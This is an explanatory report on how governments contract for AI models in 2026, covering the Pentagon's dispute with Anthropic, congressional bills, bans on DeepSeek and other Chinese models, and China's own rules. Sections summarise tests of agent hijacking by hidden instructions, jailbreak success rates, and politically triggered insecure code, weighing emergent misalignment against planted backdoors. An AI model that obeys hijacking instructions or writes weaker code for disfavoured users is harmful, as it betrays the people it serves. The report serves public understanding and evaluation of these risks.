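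The draft contained sensible protections against unannounced updates. Contractors would have had to make reasonable efforts to offer 30 days of access to a major new version before retiring the old one, and to give notice within seven days of any change that materially weakened safety guardrails. An agency and a supplier could also have renegotiated the licence in an individual order, though this would mostly have helped suppliers the agency badly wanted.

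After industry objected, GSA proposed a revision on 17 June. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, an analysis by the law firm Venable, describes the new licence as "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The licence also covers only the model's commercially available features unless the parties specify otherwise. An agency that buys a model to summarise public comments would no longer get the right to use it for every other lawful purpose, so the supplier would regain much of its control. GSA also appears to have replaced the American-only rule with protections against control by foreign governments. It exempted language models that are incidental to a purchase but did not define "incidental".

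GSA took comments on the revision until 3 August. The revision remains a proposal unless the agency adopts it, so for now civilian agencies and their suppliers negotiate under their existing contracts and the budget office's guidance.

For national security agencies, the White House moved in the opposite direction. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the military and the intelligence agencies. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the memorandum directs agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy. A supplier could read that as a warning not to object repeatedly to how an agency uses its model, even if the supplier never breaks its contract. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of models from several suppliers, which should make any single supplier easier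 to drop.

### Who should decide?

Officials who want unrestricted terms object that a supplier which forbids a lawful operation puts its own judgment above that of elected leaders. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes their rules, but they do not choose an AI company's board. The objection is stronger when the government has fewer alternative suppliers. A company that states its limits before signing controls only its own product, and officials who accept those limits have made the decision themselves. But if every frontier developer insisted on the same limit, a few executives would be setting military policy. The Pentagon was not in that position in 2026, when Anthropic's main rivals were willing to sign.

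Commanders also need to know that a model will work in the middle of an operation. This is a good reason to object to filters and trained refusals, which can stop a task without warning, but not to contract terms. The Pentagon didn't follow this reasoning when it expelled Anthropic, whose two limits were only contractual, and accepted OpenAI's classifiers, which OpenAI can update at its discretion. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether the classifiers block requests or only report them. If they block requests, OpenAI has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had.

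Suppliers answer that "lawful" covers too much. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons outright. The rules are the Pentagon's own, and the deputy defence secretary can waive them when there is an urgent military need. A company that agrees to any lawful use therefore lets its customer widen the range of permitted uses. Surveillance law also leaves a gap, because agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers that they would often need a warrant to demand from a phone company. A model can search and combine such data on a scale that no team of analysts could manage.

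The usual reply, that legislators should fill these gaps, is right in principle, but suppliers had to decide in 2026 whether to sign under the law as it stood. OpenAI's March addition also suggests that the Pentagon can accept a limit stricter than the law, since buying commercial data is generally legal. The Pentagon might respond that the addition only confirms what it already considered unlawful. OpenAI reports that officials said they regard mass domestic surveillance as illegal.

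A developer also knows things about its model that a customer doesn't, because it sees failures across millions of users and knows what it trained the model to do. Aircraft makers have similar knowledge and publish limits on speed and load, which a pilot in combat may decide to exceed. The comparison supports a duty to warn the military and help it test the model more than it supports a power to forbid uses. A prohibition is easier to justify when the customer can't judge the warning for itself. There is some reason for concern about that here, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

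People who want unrestricted terms usually accept that a company may refuse a sale. For most military products, that is enough to let a company stay out of a particular project. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. But one sale of a general-purpose model covers thousands of possible tasks, so a supplier that may not limit uses can avoid a particular project only by refusing the customer entirely. Two months after leaving the contest, Google agreed to supply a model that could help others write the drone software.

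### What Congress has done

A statute would remove much of this dispute, because a contract that allows any lawful use no longer covers a use once Congress outlaws it. The statute would also apply equally to every supplier and come from elected officials. Congress usually legislates on such matters through the annual defence authorisation act.

The act for fiscal 2026 mostly created procedures. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons and develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework is not due until June 2027, and the first full set of assessments not until January 2028. Suppliers will have replaced their current models several times by then.

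The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, which would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, which would have to keep records of how it selects targets. The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association points out that the draft largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted as part of its base text. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. If the draft had been law in January, it would have addressed part of Anthropic's concern about weapons but little of its concern about surveillance.

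The House committee asked for less. Its draft gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for authorising and ending the use of force. The full House had passed its version by October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In the Senate, a motion on 14 July to move towards debating its bill received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

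Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill, which Vincent reported on 8 October, that would set reporting duties for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights, along with past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. They would also have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would learn much of what a developer knows about its model's dangers, but the developer would gain no right to forbid a use, even one it objected to on principle. The bill therefore suits people who think a supplier should warn of dangers and the government should decide how to use the model.

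The latest text of the fiscal 2027 act is dated 8 December 2026 and appears to be a compromise between the two chambers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot program on automated tools for managing data security in AI systems, and requirements for autonomy in unmanned surface vessels. The data security program would address the risk of leaks, not what the military may ask a model to do. The Senate committee's rules on human judgment will narrow the meaning of "lawful" in the suppliers' contracts only if the president signs an act that includes them.

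## Why have governments barred Chinese models, and what counts as a Chinese model?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned a model the Pentagon already used, but governments restricted Chinese developers much earlier, often before officials relied on their models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones of the time at step-by-step reasoning. People could use it through a free app, programmers could pay for it as an online service, and anyone could download the weights. Within a month, authorities in at least six countries had restricted it in some way.

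Most of the early measures applied to the app. The model's weights are a harder problem, because a copy running on a computer the developer doesn't control need not send any data to China.

### Restrictions in eight countries

| Where and when | Legal basis | Who must comply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Data protection law | DeepSeek | Use of Italians' data by the app and online service |
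| India, January 2025 | Internal office rule | Finance ministry staff | AI tools on office devices, including ChatGPT |
| Taiwan, January and February 2025 | State information security rules | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | DeepSeek's products and services |
| Australia, February 2025 | Protective security rules | Federal departments and agencies | "Products, applications and web services" |
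| South Korea, February 2025 | Information security; data protection law | Several ministries; DeepSeek | The online service on ministry computers; new app downloads, until April |
| Virginia, February 2025 | Governor's executive order | State agencies, staff and contractors | Use on state equipment and networks |
| Germany, June 2025 | Data protection law and EU rules for online platforms | Apple and Google, which had to review the complaint | The app |
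| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Cybersecurity law | State administration | The app, website and programming interface, but not isolated local copies |
| Pentagon, December 2025 | Defence authorisation act | The department, and contractors in their work for it | Any AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed |
| US intelligence agencies, December 2025 | The same act | Intelligence systems | DeepSeek as a "covered application" |
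| US civilian agencies, July 2026 | The 2018 supply chain act | Civilian agencies, except for national security systems | DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products developed with them |

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. European law allows a company to send personal data abroad only if the data stay properly protected there, and Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek had not shown this for China. She reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it. Privacy law protects the whole public, but it hardly applies to the model's weights, because someone who runs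 a downloaded copy gives DeepSeek no data.

Taiwan and Australia relied on rules for protecting the state's own information, which bind officials but not private users. Australia's rules refer to "products", which could include the model weights, though the government's stated concern was the data that DeepSeek collects. The Czech cybersecurity agency explicitly exempted open models that an organisation runs itself, as long as the system has no contact with DeepSeek's servers.

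South Korea used both kinds of law. Its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Its privacy regulator had the company suspend new downloads of its app, then let them resume in April after the company revised its privacy terms. The resumption did not by itself end the ministries' blocks, which protected official information.

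The Indian memo is hard to class as an anti-Chinese measure, because it named ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek and warned staff about confidential documents, which are at risk on any outside company's servers. Within days, India's IT minister said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

### How the American bans widened

U.S. states acted against DeepSeek before Congress did. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the executive branch led in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models on state devices. Virginia's order bans anyone from using DeepSeek on the state's wireless networks, which would include visitors using their own phones. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning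 use of Deepseek* lists the governor's reasons, which included possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted data and the model's failure to block harmful prompts.

Congress banned some Chinese AI from the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The main provision, reproduced in the AI-law database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer. The ban also covers AI from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%, directly or indirectly. Contractors may not use such AI in performing a Pentagon contract. They may use it in unrelated work, whereas section 889 bars them from using Huawei equipment even there. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for research,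 security testing, military operations or critical functions, but must then reduce the risks.

Section 1532 treats other Chinese developers differently. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" to include any AI developer domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but it only requires the secretary to "consider issuing" guidance against those he finds to be a national security risk. Contractors have to stop using these companies' models only if he issues that guidance. Two summaries of the law overstate the ban. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's commentary, places all such companies within it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a prohibition on systems from the four countries. A contractor that relied on either summary might give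 up Alibaba's Qwen models when the law didn't require it to.

Freshfields is more convincing when it warns that contractors will have to trace the origin and ownership of their models. It expects agencies to ask for certificates of compliance, and the government could bring a fraud claim against a company that provides a false one.

A separate part of the act bars DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to develop initial standards, and the rule depends on the term "covered application". That term fits an app more naturally than a file of model weights.

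The civilian agencies came last, when the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, ordered them on 24 July 2026 to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. He acted on the recommendation of the Federal Acquisition Security Council, under the same 2018 act that the intelligence director had used against Acronis. The public learned of the order only in October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026).

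Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order, which gave agencies 60 days from its issuance to request an exception with a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. The agencies presumably received the order in July, but their software suppliers may not have known that the agencies needed to apply for an exception.

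The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This clearly includes a help-desk tool that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It might also include a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers, or a payroll program whose author wrote some of the code with DeepSeek's help. Agencies would find the last reading almost impossible to enforce, because finished code rarely shows which model was used to write it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that even products that run on DeepSeek are hard to track.

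The Chinese government accused the US government of "overstretching the concept of national security". China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state newspaper *Global Times*.

### Other Chinese developers and private companies

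Other developers face fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Texas added Alibaba and several other Chinese AI developers to its list of technologies barred from state devices. In June 2026 the Pentagon issued a new notice of Chinese military companies (Federal Register, 2026). The definition in section 1532 covers the companies on that list, but it also covers any AI developer domiciled in China, so the list matters mainly for companies based elsewhere. Neither listing nor domicile leads to a ban on a company's models until the secretary issues his guidance.

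Private American companies may still use DeepSeek, whose models are mostly free and widely available in the United States, according to the Associated Press story *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). American companies have increasingly turned to Chinese models to cut costs. In July CNBC reported that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of these models, according to Cooper's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (2026) in Engadget. A ban on government use can discourage some corporate use without a new law. Experts in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the Homeland Security order to influence which models software firms and cloud companies choose. A firm with even one federal customer may prefer to offer a single product without Chinese components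 rather than maintain two separate versions.

### Data exposure

Officials have given several reasons for the bans, often listing them together. The Homeland Security notice refers to "multiple threat vectors" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*). The evidence is much better for some of these threats than for others.

Data exposure is the best-supported reason for barring Chinese models. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide legal powers to enter private companies' systems. The order cites DeepSeek's privacy policy and an analysis by the security firm NowSecure that found several critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. VentureBeat also mentions a DeepSeek database that the security firm Wiz found exposed in January 2025, the kind of careless lapse that would let in criminals as well as spies.

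The order refers to what "may result" if officials enter sensitive data, and it doesn't require proof that anyone has read the data. A ministry can't see what happens on a server in China, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that the data are safe. But these concerns apply to the app and the online service, and they give no reason to ban a copy of the model on a disconnected network.

### Obeying the wrong instructions

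The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, has run the main government tests. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, as described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One set of tests concerned agent hijacking. An AI agent that sorts a person's email might open a message containing hidden instructions to forward the person's passwords, and a well-trained agent ignores them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. This is a serious weakness for an agency that wants agents to read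 messages from the public, and it is present wherever the model's weights are run.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user disguises a forbidden request to get around the model's training. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters more to the police than to an agency whose own staff aren't making such requests.

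The source has an interest in the result. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced it as proof that "American AI dominates", and the White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models as part of a plan for American leadership. NIST's announcement also gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, so the actual rates could be 60% and 5%, or 6% and 0.5%. Still, DeepSeek's weights are public, so a sceptic can repeat the tests. A larger problem is that all three DeepSeek models date from 2025, and a government choosing a model now would need results for the current version.

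Weak defences are also poor evidence of hostile intent, because a developer of any nationality that put less effort into safety training would get the same results.

### Censorship and insecure code

The evidence for censorship is strong too. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the open R1 model refused to answer questions about the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet.

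CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether such training also affects work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike, an American security company, downloaded the full R1 model and ran it without DeepSeek's app or online filters. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. With five attempts at each, that made 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the security of the code on a scale from 1 to 5.

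When the prompt didn't say who the code was for, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% Lawfare reports for a Western open model. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though 43% is closer. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the normal rate. The worst of 121 descriptions will look bad partly by luck, and a human check of 85 answers found that the grading model was wrong about roughly one in eleven. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several subjects that the Chinese government censors, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement.

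R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the whole task in its written reasoning and then refused. Since CrowdStrike was running the bare weights, the refusals must come from training. A foreign ministry's human rights office could run into both problems while building an ordinary website, and moving the model to a domestic server would not fix either.

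### Is there evidence of sabotage?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, although VentureBeat implies intent by describing DeepSeek as "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese regulation. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, which then makes its work worse in general when those names appear. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for narrow training that has broad, unplanned effects. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm the cause, but this explanation fits the data better than sabotage does. A saboteur would be unlikely to choose an effect that only raises the number of flawed answers from 48 to 68, or to draw attention to it with outright refusals.

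The Homeland Security order states that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reports a planted backdoor, but their tests, like any acceptance test, would probably have missed a well-hidden one, so sabotage remains possible but unproven. The 2018 act doesn't require proof of tampering, but officials mislead the public when they list sabotage beside data exposure as if the evidence for both were equally strong.

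### Four tests of origin

Lawmakers can easily name DeepSeek in a law, but to bar "Chinese models" they need a test of what makes a model Chinese. They have at least four to choose from.

A model's place of development is where the developer designed and trained it. This matters because the local state may be able to order the developer to tamper with the model. The place of development becomes uncertain when a company trains models in several countries or rents computing power abroad.

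A model can be classed as Chinese by its ownership, meaning who controls or funds its developer. Section 1532 uses this test in the 20% rule for High-Flyer. Lawyers know how to investigate shareholdings, but an owner can sell, and if an American fund bought DeepSeek, the weights of its existing models would stay the same.

Place of hosting means where the model runs and who operates the servers. It is the right test for data exposure, and customers can check it fairly easily, but it does not affect what the model learned in training.

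A model's ancestry is the series of earlier models it was built from. Developers often take someone else's weights and train them further, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. The ancestry test matters because refusals, biases and backdoors can survive that further training, but it is also the hardest test to verify.

| Case | Development | Ownership | Hosting | Ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
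| DeepSeek's own app | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| R1 on an American cloud | Chinese | Chinese developer, American host | American | Chinese |
| An American coding model built on Kimi | Chinese, then American | American | American | Chinese |
| DeepSeek's small version of R1 built on Llama | American, then Chinese | Chinese | Wherever the user runs it | American weights, Chinese training text |
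| A South Korean model with a Qwen component | Mostly South Korean | South Korean | South Korean | Mixed |

### Chinese weights in American products

Microsoft made DeepSeek's R1 model available on its Azure cloud within days of the model's release. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app because of where the data go and the risk of propaganda. Microsoft's restriction thus depended on who hosted the model. Smith added that Microsoft had been able to modify the model to remove harmful side effects, which requires access to the weights.

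In the United States, Section 1532 bars any AI that DeepSeek developed, including a copy on Microsoft's servers, and the Homeland Security order has the same effect for civilian agencies. The Czech exemption, by contrast, could allow a DeepSeek model if the government ran it locally.

Other American companies build products on Chinese weights and sell them under their own names. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, acknowledged that its Composer 2 model had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It said most of the computing power had gone into its own later training. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that its customer service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A federal agency could buy products like these without breaking either of the federal bans, because the underlying models come from Moonshot and Alibaba, not DeepSeek.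 The first draft of the GSA's contract clause would have excluded them through its "American AI" rule, but the agency appears to have dropped that rule.

The treatment of derivatives is uncertain even for DeepSeek. Section 1532 covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". On the most natural reading, DeepSeek must also have developed the successor. If an American company retrained R1 and renamed it, the Pentagon would have to argue that DeepSeek still developed the result. That argument is good if the changes were light, but weaker if the American company did most of the training. The Homeland Security order avoids this problem by covering products "developed using" DeepSeek, but it is much vaguer about which products that includes.

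A model can also descend from another through its training text. DeepSeek made several small models by training other developers' models on answers from the full R1, a technique called distillation. One of them started from Meta's Llama, so a test based only on copied weights would classify it as a descendant of an American model. But CrowdStrike found the same political effects in it, often in a more extreme form, so the bias had evidently passed through the training text.

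A rule that counted such text would be very hard to limit. According to Bot Mutiny, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI stated in September 2026 that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American frontier models. If training on a model's answers gives the new model the same national origin, DeepSeek's own models may be partly American. Developers everywhere also train on web pages that contain text from many models, most of it unlabeled.

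### The South Korean contest

South Korea had to decide these matters in public. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national foundation model. The government would support the teams and planned to eliminate them in rounds. It wanted a model the country could develop without depending on foreign technology, so entrants had to design and train their own.

Shortly before the first results, a rival developer alleged that the model from Upstage, one of the five, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. The rival had compared some of the small sets of numbers that regulate signals between a model's layers and found them remarkably similar. Upstage presented its training records at a public session. It also showed that these numbers are similar even in unrelated models, and the rival apologised. Similar weights are therefore good evidence of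 copying only when the same weights would differ between unrelated models.

Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, entered a model that used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers the language model can process. Nobody disputed that the encoder's weights came from Qwen. Naver argued that it was sensible to reuse a proven component that it could replace, and that the core of the model was its own. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the entry, ruling that it did not meet the independence requirement. NC AI was also eliminated in that round, because of its overall score.

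The ruling suited the contest's aim of developing the ability to build an encoder, because a team that takes one from abroad has not shown that it can build its own. It was harder to justify on security grounds. The immediate risk to supply was small, since Naver already held a copy of the encoder that Alibaba could not switch off. The ministry's rule also applied equally to American components, and it would make a poor security test because it excludes components whether or not they are dangerous.

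### Do bans on weights miss the risk?

Critics of the bans can cite the Czech exemption, because the best-documented danger is that data reach China, and running the weights locally removes it. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give a state more control than any contract with an American company, because no company can withdraw them under a usage policy. He also notes that the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from China. On this view, banning them pushes agencies towards closed models that they cannot inspect or keep.

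Grogan makes a strong argument about withdrawal, but his argument about quality is weak. He claims that open models have matched the frontier, but CAISI found in 2025 that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. A government also needs new versions, and would depend for them on a Chinese company that might stop publishing its weights.

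Defenders of the bans reply that some of the problems are in the weights. The refusals and the insecure code appeared when CrowdStrike ran R1 by itself, and the vulnerability to hijacking is also present wherever the model runs. Retraining helps with known faults. In February 2025, for example, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But nobody can be sure that retraining has removed a backdoor without knowing what the backdoor does.

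The reply justifies a ban on DeepSeek's weights in weapons and intelligence systems, where one hidden behaviour could be disastrous and other models are available. It is less persuasive for an office that wants to run the model on an offline computer to summarise public comments. That office could test for refusals and poor code beforehand, and nobody could hijack the model to send data out.

A ban by name also lets through other models with the same faults. The federal bans don't cover Qwen or Kimi, for example. CrowdStrike warns that similar biases could affect any model, especially one trained to follow an ideology. A rule that set a maximum rate of successful hijacking, and required every supplier to pass the same tests, would exclude easily hijacked models whether they were American or Chinese. The tests would not detect a backdoor, so an agency with secrets to protect would still want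 to know which earlier models a product was built from. At present it mostly has to rely on the seller for that information.

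## How does China treat foreign and domestic model suppliers?

Chinese rules rarely mention American models by name, but together they leave officials almost no lawful way to use one. Beijing wrote several of these rules for chips, telecoms equipment or cloud services, before anyone sold language models to governments. The leading American developers mostly do not offer their models in China, so few willing suppliers have tested the rules. China uses other controls for its own developers, and it tightened them considerably in 2026.

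### Rules that keep foreign models out

| Rule | In force | Who must comply | Effect on a foreign model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could sway public opinion |
| Cybersecurity Review Measures | June 2020; revised version February 2022 | Operators of critical infrastructure | The state can review, and in effect forbid, a purchase |
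| State secrets law | Revised version May 2024 | Anyone who handles state secrets | Nobody may send secrets to a model over an ordinary internet connection |
| Data export rules | September 2022; relaxed March 2024 | Organisations sending "important" data, or large amounts of personal data, abroad | The customer needs official approval before such data reach a foreign server |
| Government procurement law | January 2003; new product standard January 2026 | Public bodies | Domestic products come first, with a 20% price advantage |

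The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) govern services offered to the public, such as chatbots. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked. The measures do not cover models that an institution uses only internally, so they would not by themselves stop a ministry from downloading Meta's Llama for its own staff.

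TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, told Chinese companies that build on someone else's model to use only foundation models registered with the authorities. A Chinese firm that ran a public chatbot on an unregistered GPT model would break that rule. The document also asked for a security assessment of the underlying hardware and software.

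China's data rules apply to prompts much as they do to other files. A power company that pastes its grid plans into a chatbot hosted in California has exported them, and if the plans count as "important data", the company needed approval first. The rules place few limits on running open-weight models on a server in China, because no data leaves the country.

Since 2003, China's procurement law has required public bodies to buy domestic goods and services unless none are available on reasonable terms, but for most of that time it did not clearly define "domestic". The standard in force since January 2026 considers whether a product is made in China and how much of its component cost arises there, so products from a foreign-owned factory in China can qualify. This test works for hardware such as printers, but it is much less clear how an official would apply it to a file of model weights, which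 isn't made in a factory.

A separate scheme called xinchuang ("information technology application innovation") probably matters more in sensitive offices. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes it as a framework for replacing foreign hardware and software with Chinese products. An office that already uses Huawei processors has a practical reason to choose a model that Chinese engineers have adapted to run on them.

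### The review of Micron

The *Cybersecurity Review Measures* (2021) are the closest Chinese equivalent to the American exclusion powers. They apply when an operator of critical infrastructure buys a network product or service that may affect national security. Akin Gump's *China Issues New Cybersecurity Review Measures* (2020) lists telecoms, energy, finance, transport, health and defence technology among the sectors covered. The law firm CMS says the products include application software and cloud services, so the measures seem to cover a model supplied in either form.

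Reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control a system or steal data, and whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could interrupt its supply. The buyer must get the supplier to promise not to take users' data unlawfully and not to cut off supply or support without good reason. An American model supplier could hardly make the second promise with confidence, because the US government could order it to stop supplying China. A usage policy that lets the supplier suspend a customer might also be a problem, depending on what the reviewers accept as a good reason.

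The regulator has used these powers against Micron, a major American supplier of memory chips. On 31 March 2023 it opened a review of the products Micron sold in China. DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) translates the notice, which mentioned protecting the supply chain of critical infrastructure but gave few other details. Seven weeks later the regulator announced that Micron had failed the review and that operators of critical infrastructure were to stop buying from it (Xu, 2023, *US Chipmaker Micron Fails China Cybersecurity Review*).

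The regulator did not specify which risks it had found or in which products, the South China Morning Post noted. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). Retaliation is a plausible motive, since the review came less than six months after Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China. But outsiders cannot rule out a real fault, because the findings were not published.

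China's ban on Micron was narrower than the American treatment of Huawei, because private buyers outside critical infrastructure could still use Micron's chips. It is still a strong precedent for models. The regulator failed Micron without naming a defect, and it could do the same to a model supplier more easily, because engineers understand a model's weights far less well than memory chips. The American order against Acronis was about as secretive towards the public, but Acronis had a statutory route to a federal appeals court, while Chinese courts are not expected to overturn national security findings.

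### Must Chinese companies help the intelligence services?

Foreign governments that bar Chinese models usually argue that a Chinese developer could not refuse an order from its own state. They most often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask for the help they need.

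Huawei contested this reading in 2018. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun told the US telecoms regulator that the law does not let agencies order companies to plant backdoors, and that it requires agencies to act lawfully and respect companies' rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the wording matters less than what a company could do if an agency ignored it. Chinese courts do not independently check the security services. Some specialists go further and think Article 7 hardly matters, because the state could pressure companies long before 2017.

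Clarke's argument is more convincing for a government choosing a supplier. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one of two courts, while it is hard to imagine DeepSeek suing the Ministry of State Security. But the argument is about what the Chinese state could do, and it doesn't show that any agency has ordered a developer to alter a model. No such order is publicly known.

The nearest thing to evidence of contact is a November 2026 report by two US House committees. It said that people linked to a cyber intelligence unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a Beijing developer, several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a link between Zhipu and the unit, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). They did not report what the visitors discussed, so the unit could have been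 buying software.

### Developers as national assets

China also guards its developers against foreign buyers and recruiters. Engineers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad since early 2026, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. In September officials began telling some executives that their spouses and children need approval too. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, university researchers and managers of state companies (정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*).

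Under State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026, China can stop citizens who break its technology import and export regulations from leaving the country. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) adds that those who commit offences abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. The rules also cover Chinese citizens working for foreign companies, according to a Kyodo report summarised by RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*. Neither report establishes how officials will apply the rules.

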